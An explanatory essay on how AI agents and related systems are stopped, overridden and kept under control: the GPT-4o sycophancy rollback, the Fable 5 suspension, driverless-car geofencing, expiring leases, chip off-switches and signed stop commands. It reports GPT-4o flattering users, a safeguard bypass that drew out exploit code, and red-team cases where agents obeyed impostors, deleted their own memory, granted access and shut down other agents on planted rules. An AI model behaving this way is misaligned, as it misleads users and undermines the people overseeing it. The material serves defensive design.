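In April 2025, OpenAI used the fastest layer first and then the most thorough one after an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company released and then withdrew an update. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. The company watched early usage for two days, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began returning to the previous version. This took about 24 hours because the rollback was itself a large deployment, and engineers had to keep the service stable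 and avoid causing new problems.

OpenAI had tested the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, and its automated evaluations generally looked good. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy, and the company decided to trust the positive results. A longer trial with the same measurements might well have led to the same decision, since people tend to give good ratings to a model that flatters them.

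The company's early explanation was that several changes had each looked beneficial alone but did harm in combination. One of them rewarded the model in training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. This weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI employee, had initially blamed the system prompt. In a post that Willison reproduces in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*, McLaughlin wrote that the original message had "unintended behavior effects" and that the team had "found an antidote". Willison also obtained the prompt's text from before and after the change. The earlier version told the model to adapt to the user's tone and preference over the course of a conversation. The prompt and the model's training may both have contributed to the behavior. New instructions could counteract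 a tendency that training had strengthened, but not remove it. OpenAI credited the new instructions with mitigating "much of the negative impact", without giving a measurement, and still withdrew the model version the next day.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company's specification for its models already had an entire section against sycophancy. But OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could block a release. It afterwards added such tests to its launch process and undertook to treat behaviour problems as reasons to hold back a model, even when trial users were happy. It also planned an optional early testing phase for some releases and promised to announce even subtle updates.

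### The withdrawal and return of Fable 5

Anthropic's case in June 2026 went the other way, from a very broad restriction to a narrow one. On 9 June the company released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable had much stronger safeguards, including classifiers that blocked requests related to cyberattacks.

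*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic had covertly limited the model's usefulness for AI research. Within a day, researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage", and it then dropped the policy. When a restriction is hidden, users who get a poor answer can't tell whether the model is incapable or a rule has interfered, so they may draw false conclusions from their own work.

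The government's order to bar foreign nationals from both models came on Friday 12 June. It applied inside and outside the United States, including to Anthropic's foreign employees. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives its arrival time as 5:21 pm Eastern, and Perez cites a report by the news site Axios that the company had 90 minutes to comply.

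Anthropic could not verify nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone but left its other models running. Even a complete register of account holders might not have been enough, because, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig pointed out, people can also use a model indirectly through an employer's internal tools, autonomous agents or systems that automatically pass requests on. A provider that knew the employer's nationality would still not know which person was using the model.

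The order's target also fitted the reported problem poorly. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit one. An American could have used the same method. The government may have had other reasons, but its letter gave no details of its concern. Anthropic objected that a narrow bypass should not be a reason to withdraw a product from hundreds of millions of people, and said that the same standard would essentially halt new releases across the industry.

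Over the next two weeks, Anthropic examined the Amazon report with Amazon and the government. In Anthropic's tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could produce the exploit. It nevertheless trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Harmless coding and debugging requests now triggered the classifier more often. This time, the user receives a notice when a request is blocked, and an older model, Opus 4.8, answers it instead. Government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, judged both extremely strong.

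Access then returned in stages. On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the export controls. Fable 5 became available worldwide through Anthropic's services on 1 July, and the large cloud platforms were to follow. Until 7 July, many subscribers could use at most half of their weekly allowance on Fable. In *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) calls the outcome a "fragile truce" between the company and the administration.

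Moving from the broad restriction to the narrow one took 19 days. Anthropic could withdraw the models within hours because it already had the means to switch them off, but the classifier had to be designed, trained and tested after the problem came to light. Providers can shorten this interval by deciding beforehand which distinctions they may need to make. For nationality, that would mean collecting identity documents from ordinary users, which would reduce their privacy and might never be useful. Separating verified organisations from the general public is easier, and Anthropic could restore Mythos to selected organisations first because it already knew who they were.

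### Ordering driverless cars out of an area

Rules based on location are much easier to enforce than rules based on nationality, since a driverless car has to track its position. Since 1 July 2026, section 38751 of California's Vehicle Code (reproduced by FindLaw, 2025) has allowed firefighters, police officers and emergency dispatchers to send a company an "emergency geofencing message" that directs its cars to leave or avoid an area. The company must pass the direction to its fleet within two minutes.

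The official may send the order by any commonly available means of communication, and it does not have to be machine-readable. The official may identify the place by an address, an intersection, coordinates or any other customary description. A phone call about a fire at a particular street corner would therefore seem to qualify, and the company would have two minutes to turn it into a boundary on a map and send it out. The official must also say how long the restriction will initially last. A company has 30 business days to give a new official the information needed to send such messages, so a fire department that first asks for it during a fire may not get it in time.

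The company has two minutes to issue the direction, but the cars may take longer to comply. A car travelling at 30 miles an hour covers a mile in two minutes, so one that was a mile away when the message arrived could reach the fire before receiving its new instructions. The statute doesn't require the company to confirm that the area is clear. However, the official can phone a remote operator, who must answer within 30 seconds and be able to immobilise a car or have it moved.

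A stricter, earlier draft from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV, 2026) prohibited driverless cars from operating in the area until the agency that sent the message allowed them back. Commenters objected that this went further than the statute, and the department agreed in its *Final Statement of Reasons*. Under the department's *Order to Adopt*, the company has to issue the direction, and the restriction lasts for the stated period unless the official extends it.

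If a busy official forgets about the message, the adopted rule reopens the street to driverless cars even if the fire is still burning, whereas the draft would have kept it closed for longer than necessary. Keeping a street closed too long seems preferable in an emergency, although it could also leave passengers stranded or send cars on long detours.

The department's public description is stricter than the regulation's wording. In *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), the California DMV says that cars inside the zone must leave, no others may enter, and it may restrict or suspend the company's permit for violations. A company might therefore still face consequences if it issued the direction on time but its cars drove in anyway.

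A further law will give authorities better information. According to CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026), from July 2028 companies must immediately tell local dispatchers where their cars are and what condition they are in if a fleet-wide failure may create a traffic hazard or impede an emergency response. They will also have to give the DMV quarterly data on how they responded to such failures and to officials' requests.

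The state can also restrict a fleet for longer than one emergency. The DMV's rules for test vehicles allow it to limit the number of cars, the area, the type of road, the weather or the hours of operation, and it can do so immediately if there is an imminent hazard. To have a restriction lifted, the company submits data on how it corrected the problem. Kelety (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* that the department banned Waymo's cars from the state's freeways in November 2026 after recent incidents. Waymo went further than the order required. Aguilar Prieto (2026) notes in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* that the company suspended freeway driving in all five of the operating areas where it had allowed it, out of 13 in total. The five included Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Its service on ordinary streets could continue,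 because the cars can tell a freeway from a street.

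## Confirming that a command took effect, and stopping by default

A fire crew has to deal with any driverless car that never received the order to leave, even if the company sent that order on time. Supervisors of AI agents have a similar problem. They need to find out what a command changed and have protection in case it never arrives.

### Sent, received, applied, verified

Suppose the supplier of the invoice agent orders its 400 gateways to refuse all payments. A green "stopped" beside a gateway on the supplier's dashboard could then mean any of four things.

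| State | What the supplier has | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sent | Its own record that the order went out | The gateway may be offline |
| Received | A reply that the gateway has the order | The gateway may have crashed before loading it |
| Applied | The gateway's report that it now refuses payments | The report may be mistaken, or the agent may have another route to the bank |
| Verified | Evidence from somebody else, such as the bank's records | The evidence covers only that bank |

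The first three states depend on the supplier's own equipment. The same software usually enforces a block and reports it, so one fault can affect both. A gateway also can't report payments that bypass it.

Outside evidence can also mislead. If an agent pays about one invoice an hour, at random times, ten minutes without a payment mean very little, because a running agent would go that long without paying about 85% of the time. A quicker test is to try a payment that the stop should block. With the customer's consent, the supplier can use the agent's credential to send one cent between two of the customer's own accounts, first through the gateway and then directly to the bank. Each result shows whether the stop works on that route.

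### The two generals problem

When a link can lose messages, no number of confirmations can make both ends certain that they agree. Computer scientists illustrate this with two generals whose armies are camped on either side of an enemy valley. They win if they attack together and lose if one attacks alone. They can communicate only by messenger, and the enemy may capture any messenger they send.

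The first general sends the message "attack at dawn". She can't safely attack until she knows it arrived, so the second general sends a confirmation. Now he can't safely attack until he knows his confirmation arrived, so she has to confirm the confirmation, and so on without end.

No exchange of messages, however clever, can guarantee a joint attack. Suppose one could, and take the shortest exchange that does. The enemy might capture the last messenger. The general who sent that message can't tell and attacks anyway, so the other general must also attack without having received it. But then a shorter exchange, without the last message, would also guarantee a joint attack, which contradicts the assumption.

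Stopping an agent is easier than coordinating an attack, because the gateway can act on the first order it receives, whether or not the supervisor knows that it arrived. A single confirmation is then enough for the supervisor. Without one, the supervisor can't tell whether the order or the confirmation was lost. If the link loses 1% of messages in each direction, about 2% of orders bring no confirmation. In about half of these cases the order arrived and only the confirmation was lost, so the odds that the stop worked are roughly even.

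The supervisor should send the order again, with the same number so that the gateway recognises it as a repeat. On such a link, the probability of three orders in a row going unanswered by chance is about 1 in 127,000. A broken link is a much more likely explanation, and further orders won't get through either.

### Permission that runs out

The remedy is to let the agent act only while it has a permission that expires unless someone renews it, so that silence leads to a stop. Such a permission is called a lease, a term that Gray and Cheriton used in *Leases* (1989) for a way to keep copies of files up to date. In their example, a workstation fetches a program file from a server and may use its own copy for ten seconds without checking again. If someone wants to install a new version in that time, the server first asks the workstation for approval. If the workstation doesn't answer, the server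 waits until the ten seconds are over and then no longer needs approval.

For the invoice agent, a 60-second lease could work as follows.

1. The credential service gives the agent program a pass that the tool gateway will accept for 60 seconds.
2. Every 15 seconds, the program asks for a new pass, valid for another 60 seconds.
3. Before issuing it, the service checks that the supervisor hasn't withdrawn permission and that the agent's recent payments are within limits.
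4. The gateway checks the pass before every payment.
5. To stop the agent, the supervisor tells the service to issue no more passes. No message has to reach the agent.
6. The last pass expires, and the gateway refuses further payments.

The same thing happens if the network fails or the credential service crashes. Gray and Cheriton's method assumes that computers may crash or lose messages but otherwise follow the rules. The gateway has to do the checking because an agent program could break that assumption by ignoring its own expiry time and continuing.

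Leases also help when one agent takes over from another and the two must never pay invoices at the same time. With messages alone, the supervisor faces the generals' problem, since the old agent should stop only if the new one is starting, and the new one should start only if the old one has stopped. With a lease, the supervisor can wait for the old agent's permission to expire and then start the new one without hearing from the old one, though neither will be working for a short period.

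The dead man's switch is a mechanical version of the same idea. A train driver has to keep a handle or pedal pressed, and the brakes come on if the driver lets go. American law requires the blades of a walk-behind lawn mower to stop within three seconds of the user releasing the controls.

A dead man's switch fails if something other than an attentive person keeps it pressed. In 2003, a train driver near Waterfall, south of Sydney, had a fatal heart attack, and his slumped body held the pedal down. Many trains now also sound a signal that the driver has to answer. A script that renews every AI agent's lease without checking anything defeats the safeguard in the same way. An agent's renewal request shows only that its program is running, and the agent could send the same request while paying a fraudster.

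The check in step 3 is therefore essential. A person can't approve a renewal every 15 seconds, but could renew a longer lease at the start of each shift. The service could refuse the 15-second renewals once the longer lease had lapsed.

### How long the agent can continue

After the supervisor withdraws permission, the agent's activity can last at most

*T* = *L* + *ε* + *A*,

where *L* is the length of the lease, *ε* is the clock error and *A* is the duration of the longest action that may be in flight. In the worst case, the service renews the lease just before the withdrawal and the agent starts its longest action just before the lease expires. With a 60-second lease, one second of clock error and payments that take up to 30 seconds, the limit is 91 seconds. If the agent can also start a 20-minute data export that nobody can cancel, the limit is about 21 minutes. Breaking the export into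 smaller parts would then help far more than shortening the lease.

Gray and Cheriton's method removes clock error from this sum by making the holder's lease slightly shorter than the server's. The holder subtracts the message's delivery time and an allowance for clock error. With a tenth of a second for delivery and one second for clock error, a 60-second lease would end for the holder after 58.9 seconds. If the allowance was large enough, the server could then rely on the lease having ended after 60 seconds.

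A lease can also expire by accident. Suppose that 1% of renewal attempts fail, each independently of the others. If an agent tries to renew a 60-second lease every 15 seconds, the fourth attempt comes exactly when the lease runs out, so three failures in a row may be enough to stop the agent. The probability of three failures in a row is 0.01³, or 1 in a million. If the supplier has 2,000 agents making 5,760 attempts a day each, about 11 of them will stop falsely each day. Renewing every 14 seconds moves the fourth attempt to second 56, so a false stop requires four failures in a row. The probability of that is 1 in 100 million, which reduces the false stops to about one every eight days.

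The assumption of independence fails when the issuing server goes down, because every renewal then fails and all 2,000 agents stop within about a minute. The supplier can run several issuing servers, but it has to decide how many must agree to renew a lease. If any one of three servers can renew it, a server that has lost contact with the others may keep doing so after the supervisor has withdrawn permission. If two of the three must agree, the agents keep running when one server fails, and a server that has lost contact with the others cannot renew a withdrawn lease on its own.

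Restarting the server also needs caution, because it may have lost its record of which leases are still valid. Gray and Cheriton's simplest solution is for the server to save the length of the longest lease it has granted and, after a restart, wait that long before allowing any changes. For the invoice agent, that means waiting 60 seconds before starting any replacements.

Short leases stop agents sooner but need more renewals. In the file system that Gray and Cheriton measured, ten-second leases cut permission-checking traffic to a tenth of what it was without leases. Longer leases gained little, since total server traffic was already within 4.5% of what it would be if leases never expired. For 2,000 agents the load hardly matters, because renewing every 15 seconds produces only about 133 requests a second. The supplier mainly has to weigh the damage an agent could do before its lease expires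 against the length of outage the agents should be able to survive.

### Fencing tokens

A lease can expire between the check and the action. Suppose the gateway checks a pass at second 59, finds it valid and then freezes for two minutes before forwarding the payment. By the time it recovers, the lease has expired and a replacement agent may have paid the same invoice.

A fencing token closes this gap. It is a number that goes up with every new lease, and the system that receives a request uses it to reject an outdated holder:

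1. The first agent has lease 7. Its payment request, marked 7, gets stuck in the frozen gateway.
2. Lease 7 expires, and the replacement agent receives lease 8.
3. The replacement sends its payment marked 8 through another gateway. The payment service carries it out and records 8 as the highest number so far.
4. The first gateway recovers and forwards the old request. The payment service refuses it because 7 is lower than 8.

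The payment service doesn't need an accurate clock for this, but it must reliably store the highest lease number it has received. It rejects lease 7 only after receiving a higher number. If the supervisor stops an agent without replacing it, there is no lease 8, so the supervisor has to instruct the payment service to raise the minimum number it accepts. The payment service also has to check the numbers, which few banks will do for one customer's agents, so the company may have to put its own service in front of the bank and give the bank password only to that service.

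### Licences for chips

A lease at a gateway cannot stop a model that somebody has copied and is running on their own computers. Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, suggested to Hall that every data-centre chip could require a message from the authorities each minute and stop operating without it.

Policy researchers had already explored slower versions of this idea, partly as a way to enforce export controls. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues that controls on chip sales are not enough on their own and argues for mechanisms on the chips themselves.

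These proposals rely on licences that expire because a chip's owner controls what information reaches it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) points out that the owner could block any "stop" signal, so an expiring licence is the only reliable remote off-switch. A smuggled chip may also be offline in an unknown building.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes an off-switch built into AI chips. Thousands of small circuits called security blocks would be spread across each chip, and each block would control a simple but essential function, such as passing data in the right direction.

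1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero and the function it controls doesn't work.
2. The block generates a random number, which the chip's owner passes to an authoriser, such as a regulator.
3. The authoriser returns a signed licence that is valid only for that number. The owner can't reuse it, because the next request will contain a different number.
4. The block checks the signature and increases its allowance.
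5. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops its function and the chip's calculations go wrong.

The allowance counts operations, not seconds, so the owner has no clock to tamper with. But a lightly used chip could keep running long after the authoriser stopped issuing licences, provided it stayed switched on.

Petrie calculates that 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of the area of an H100, one of NVIDIA's AI chips. An attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the circuits beside them. Doing this with a focused ion beam, a tool that can alter individual circuits, would take thousands of precise edits on every chip. Petrie's main concern is a secret project with about $1 billion to spend, and a state that possesses the chips is the harder case.

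Petrie and colleagues would instead put a single guarantee processor between the chip and the outside world. A tamper-proof enclosure would contain both and could wipe their secrets or permanently disable the chip if someone broke in. The processor could require a licence for all work or only for certain kinds, such as very large training runs. It could also block the chip if its owner failed to install regular firmware updates, perhaps every three months. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) covers retrofitted hardware as well as changes to the chip itself.

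One enclosure is easier to protect than thousands of exposed blocks, but Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that it is also a single point of failure. Nobody has yet published how much a chip would slow down if all its traffic had to pass through the guarantee processor.

Ansari describes a scheme from RAND in which a chip falls back to 1% of its normal performance when its licence expires, instead of being disabled completely. RAND compares it to Intel On Demand, a commercial product that switches processor features on and off.

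None of these schemes would do much to stop an agent that is already deleting files. Petrie recommends licences that last for days, so that a network failure doesn't disable legitimate chips, but an agent can do all its damage in minutes. Such licences are better suited to stolen chips and long training runs. A one-minute signal like Nitzberg's would be fast enough for some agent incidents, but an outage at the authorities lasting slightly more than a minute would halt every data centre that depended on the signal.

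### What exists and what is only proposed

Ansari rates 20 hardware mechanisms on a scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". The ones most relevant to stopping a system vary widely in readiness.

| Mechanism | Status |
|---|---|
| A cloud provider suspends a customer's account | In routine use |
| A chip proves which firmware it is running | On sale in NVIDIA's H100, to protect customers' data |
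| Software estimates a chip's location from response times | Near-term |
| A firmware update makes existing chips require a licence | Proposed, possibly within a year, but vulnerable to physical attack |
| Security blocks inside the chip require a licence | Proposed, without a working prototype |
| A guarantee processor in a tamper-proof enclosure enforces rules | Proposed, without a working prototype |
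| Several governments must approve a training run | A concept, without a prototype |

The H100 already has much of what a licence scheme would need, including secret keys built in at the factory and a check that its firmware is genuine. But NVIDIA designed these features to protect customers who rent computing power, and they may not withstand a hostile owner with laboratory equipment. The chip also has counters for the calculations it performs, but Ansari considers them weak evidence against an adversary because engineers built them for debugging and the firmware can access them.

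Ansari cites an estimate from the CNAS researchers that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop full on-chip mechanisms, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to be in use. If work started now, that point would come between about 2032 and 2034, and older chips without the mechanism would still be running. Ansari also warns that the opportunity to require the mechanism may not last, since such a requirement is easiest to impose while only a few companies can make advanced chips.

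### The dispute over a switch in every chip

NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, a post from August 2025, states that the company's chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors." NVIDIA was responding to opposite concerns from two governments. heise online's *Nvidia's response to China* reports that China's internet regulator had accused NVIDIA of secretly building in such switches, while Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* notes that American lawmakers were considering tracking requirements. NVIDIA had a commercial reason to reassure its Chinese customers, but its technical objections still deserve an answer.

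NVIDIA's main objection is that a kill switch would be "a gift to hackers". Its chips are in medical scanners and air-traffic radar systems as well as data centres, so an attacker who gained control of the switch could do enormous harm. The company cites the Clipper Chip, a 1993 American encryption chip with built-in government access, in which researchers found fundamental flaws.

The proponents have a partial answer. An expiring licence has no "off" command for an intruder to send, so the intruder would have to block the renewals or destroy the authoriser's keys. To defend against this, Petrie suggests backup keys in several places, different keys for different batches of chips and licences long enough to allow time for repairs. Petrie and colleagues would also make their design open to public inspection, unlike a secret backdoor. Chips in small clusters, such as those in medical scanners,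 could be exempt.

But the thousands of security blocks protect the chip only against its owner, and they all still depend on the authoriser. Anyone who destroyed every copy of the authoriser's keys would eventually disable all the chips, and anyone who stole the keys could issue unlimited licences. NVIDIA's "single point of failure" has moved from the chip to the authoriser. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which discusses building an international off-switch, treats the off-switch's security as an open question and mentions threats from human hackers and from a misaligned AI that shuts off other AI activities.

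NVIDIA also objects to the loss of control, comparing a kill switch to a car dealership keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. Ansari considers politics the main obstacle to disabling chips remotely, because many states would refuse to depend on chips that a foreign authority could disable.

One response is to share the authority among several governments. Petrie and colleagues discuss licences that need signatures from one government, a majority or all of them. Suppose five governments take part. If one signature is enough, all five have to refuse before a chip stops, so one government can keep a dangerous project running. If all five must sign, any one of them can disable everybody's chips. With a majority rule, three have to refuse, so no government can stop the chips alone, but a majority can still stop the chips of a state outside it.

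Another response is to guarantee a baseline of uses whatever happens to the licence. Petrie and colleagues compare this to a "bill of rights", under which a chip could always run small workloads or models that the authorities had approved as safe. But owners could then refuse to update the baseline, and any loophole in it might be permanent.

In a 2024 article on the CNAS website, Tim Fist points to nuclear treaties as a precedent because a network of seismometers can detect underground tests. This is a good argument for verification but a weaker one for off-switches, because seismometers can reveal a forbidden test but don't let a government turn off another country's reactors.

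Lawmakers have moved faster on locating chips than on disabling them. The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require a way to verify where advanced chips are. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says NVIDIA's representatives privately told him the company could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

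NVIDIA already had a monitoring tool, Fleet Intelligence, which Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) says could indicate the country a chip is in. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reports that the company will now require certain overseas cloud providers to verify the location of their chips. Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that no company could stop smuggling alone (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026).

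A system for locating chips could also be used to stop them. A trusted server can measure how long a chip takes to answer a message. Because no signal travels faster than light, an answer within ten milliseconds proves that the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. If chips had to pass this test regularly to keep working, whoever ran the server could disable a particular chip by ignoring its requests. To limit that power, Petrie and colleagues suggest hiding the chip's identity from the server and letting the chip use servers in several countries.

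## Who can issue a command, and how the channel is secured

A stop channel is also a target for attackers. Whoever controls the supplier's stop console has power over the invoice agents of 2,000 companies. An extortionist could use it to halt every customer's payments on payday. A fraudster would rather leave the agents running and remove the rule against sending payments to recently changed account numbers.

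An override channel can fail in three ways. The gateway may obey a command from someone with no right to give it. An attacker may block a legitimate command by cutting the link, flooding it or tampering with the gateway. An authorised person may also misuse the channel. Checking signatures keeps out forged commands, but it doesn't stop an attacker from cutting the link or a dishonest administrator from misusing a valid key.

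### Why a message cannot prove who sent it

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes two weeks in which 20 researchers probed OpenClaw agents that had email, chat accounts and command lines. One agent mistook a stranger for its owner. It accepted an order to shut down, deleted the files that held its memory and settings, and gave the stranger administrative access. The agent relied on superficial cues to identify its owner, although the chat platform gives every account a permanent ID number, which had exposed the same impostor on another occasion.

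One successful attack proves that the weakness exists, but the researchers did not measure how often such an attack would work, and a newer model might be harder to fool. A better model would still have the underlying problem, because the owner's instructions, strangers' messages and web pages all reach it as text, as does any sentence that names the owner. Shapira and colleagues found that agents tend to satisfy "whoever is speaking most urgently, recently, or coercively". After a researcher reproached the same agent for a real breach of privacy, it spent over an hour promising to leave the chat server. It changed course as soon as its real owner told it to stay, but a convincing impostor might have had the same effect.

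False commands can also come from other agents. In another case from the study, an agent followed rules that an outsider had planted and tried to shut other agents down.

Asking for confirmation helps only if the answer comes through a channel other than the one in doubt. Two agents in the study received a fraudulent email claiming that an attacker had taken over a chat account they trusted. They rightly suspected the email but checked its claim by asking that same account. The enforcement point should therefore verify that a command is genuine, because it can check something harder to fake than a name or a tone of voice.

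### What a sound command contains

The gateway must establish who issued a command (authentication) and whether that person may issue it (authorisation). For example, if the supplier's duty manager orders a block on payments by customer 118's agent after a fraud report, the gateway must check that the order came from the duty manager and that the duty manager may block that agent's payments.

| Part of the command | Example | Attack or error it prevents |
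|---|---|---|
| Issuer's identity | Duty manager, key 27 | Someone exceeds their role, or hides behind a shared account |
| Scope | Refuse payments, allow reading | An order meant for payments halts everything |
| Target | Customer 118's live agent | Someone redirects a genuine order to another customer, or a test order reaches a live system |
| Sequence number | 5302 | Someone resends an old command, or two commands arrive in the wrong order |
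| Expiry | Valid until replaced | A delayed command takes effect after circumstances have changed |
| Signature | Covers all the fields above | Someone forges the command or alters it on the way |
| Log entry | Time, result and reason, stored elsewhere | The issuer denies the command, or misuse goes unnoticed |

The manager's device calculates the signature from the command and a secret key, and the gateway checks it with a matching public key.

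A signature protects only the fields it covers. In Sato's draft standard for human escalation, the reviewer signs the request number, their own identity, the decision and the time, but not the details of the action. A gateway that checked only this signature could confirm that the reviewer had approved the request, but not whether it was for a payment of €400 or €4,000. The draft therefore also requires a check of the controller's signature over the original request. It is simpler to put all the details in the command and sign them together.

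A signature also doesn't prevent replay, in which an attacker records a genuine command and sends it again. Yesterday's signed order to resume payments would still pass the signature check after today's stop. The draft now requires the controller to refuse any decision on a request that is already closed, and to log the refusal. A series of refusals may be the first sign that someone has been recording commands, so they are worth reading.

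How long a command stays valid should depend on what it does. An order to resume payments is dangerous if it arrives an hour late, so it should lapse within minutes. A stop order should stay valid until a newer command replaces it, because otherwise an attacker could defeat it by delaying it.

Even a correctly signed command proves only that someone used the manager's key. The manager can keep the key in a small device that signs only when someone touches it, and the supplier needs a quick way to cancel a stolen key. Orders from public authorities may arrive unsigned. For example, California officials can order driverless cars out of an area by phone, and the company would have to check that the caller is genuine and pass the order on within two minutes.

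### Many may stop, few may resume

A common arrangement lets many people stop a system but only a few restart it or widen its permissions. This makes sense when a mistaken stop does much less harm than a mistaken restart, as with invoice payments.

Sato's draft partly reverses this arrangement. The controller must reject an order to terminate a session unless it includes a written safety reason, whereas most approvals need no reason. A written reason is useful to investigators, but a supervisor in a hurry shouldn't have to write it first. The controller could stop the agent immediately and ask for the reason afterwards.

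Letting many people stop a system leads to nuisance stops. If 200 people can stop the invoice agents and each does so by mistake once every two years, the supplier will have 100 nuisance stops a year, or about two a week. If every one of them halted the agents for all 2,000 customers, the staff would soon look for ways to bypass the button. The supplier can limit the damage by setting how many customers' agents each person can stop according to their role. A customer's employees could stop their own company's agent, an engineer at the supplier could stop any one customer's, and only a duty manager could stop them all.

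Letting anyone press a stop button does not guarantee that someone will. Perez describes a man whose clothing caught in an escalator at a station near Boston in February 2026. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without using the marked stop button, and he later died. An organisation that lets everyone stop an agent should still make a specific person responsible for doing so.

Sabotage is harder to guard against. If a thief has one duty manager's key, and a stop takes a second but a restart takes two people 20 minutes, the thief can keep all the agents down by pressing stop every 20 minutes. The supplier could cancel the key after the first suspicious stop but leave the stop in force until someone has reviewed it. Because a restart needs two people, the thief can cause an outage but can't release a payment. That trade-off is good for invoices but poor for an agent that orders a hospital's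 medicines, where an outage may be what the attacker wants.

An attacker can also use the channel's own safeguards to block it. Under Sato's draft, a request for human judgement freezes the record it concerns, so a compromised agent could hold up work by making many requests. The draft limits one type of request to five per session in any ten-minute period and batches the rest.

Reviewers can be overloaded too. In one of the draft's examples, a purchasing agent sends 47 requests in 90 minutes. By the 40th approval, the reviewer's response time has fallen from 45 seconds to under three, and the controller imposes a 30-minute rest. An attacker could trigger such a rest just when the company needed a genuine approval. The controller must therefore raise an alarm instead of imposing the rest if more than 40% of the requests behind the apparent fatigue came from a single agent session in the last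 15 minutes. The draft also requires a second reviewer. Stop commands should have their own queue so a flood of approval requests can't delay them.

### One person or two

Requiring two people to approve a command protects against a stolen key, a hasty decision and a dishonest employee. It also delays the command and makes it less likely to go out. Suppose five managers are on call and each has a 90% chance of answering within a minute, independently of the others. The probability that nobody answers is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000, but the probability that fewer than two answer is about 1 in 2,200. The latter would be much higher at night, when all five may be asleep.

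One person should be able to stop an agent, but two should have to agree before it resumes or gets wider permissions. If an agent makes a €4,000 payment every two seconds, waiting two minutes for a second manager to approve the stop lets through 60 payments worth €240,000. A second manager can review a broad stop after it has taken effect. If nobody is available to review it, the stop should remain in force.

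The two approvers also have to be independent. If one administrator can reset both managers' passwords, that administrator can supply both approvals. Changing the list of people who may issue commands should also require two people, since anyone who can add a name alone can create a second approver.

Insiders can do damage without issuing any command. Sato considers an operator who repeatedly restarts sessions to erase signs that a reviewer is tired, so the draft counts the reviewer's whole day rather than each session separately. An insider who can edit the log can hide almost anything, so the people who run the channel should not be able to alter its records.

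### The Triton attack

Dangerous industrial plants have a separate shutdown layer, called a safety instrumented system, whose controllers monitor the process and halt it automatically when conditions become unsafe. In 2017, attackers compromised this layer at a Saudi petrochemical plant, which E&E News identifies as Petro Rabigh.

In June, a safety controller shut down part of the plant. The manufacturer's specialists took the controller to their laboratory and found nothing very unusual, and the plant restarted. On the evening of 4 August, two emergency shutdown systems tripped while the control-room screens looked normal. Investigators then discovered malware, later named Triton, which had compromised at least six controllers.

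The Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* summarises an indictment of a programmer at a Russian defence ministry institute. The indictment alleges that he and others designed Triton to let the plant run unsafely while everything appeared normal. If Triton had worked, the operators would have kept trusting a shutdown layer that might not act.

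According to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022), bugs in the malware caused an anomaly that several controllers detected, and the plant automatically entered a safe state. The plant was lucky that the attackers made a mistake, but the shutdown also depended on the controllers stopping when something was wrong with them. Signed stop commands would not have helped, because the attackers had tampered with the equipment that would carry out the stop. A test payment like the one used to verify a stop could reveal such tampering in an agent gateway.

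*Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues, 2022) blames the breach on poor security practices. The plant had not properly separated the safety network from its other networks and had left controllers open to reprogramming. The attackers had been in the corporate network for at least a year before they reached the safety system. A key switch on each controller determines whether it accepts new programs, and E&E News reports that the attackers could overwrite only controllers left in programming mode. The FBI recommends an alarm whenever the switch is set to that mode. For an agent gateway, the equivalent would be to lock the enforcement software by default and alert several people whenever someone unlocks it.

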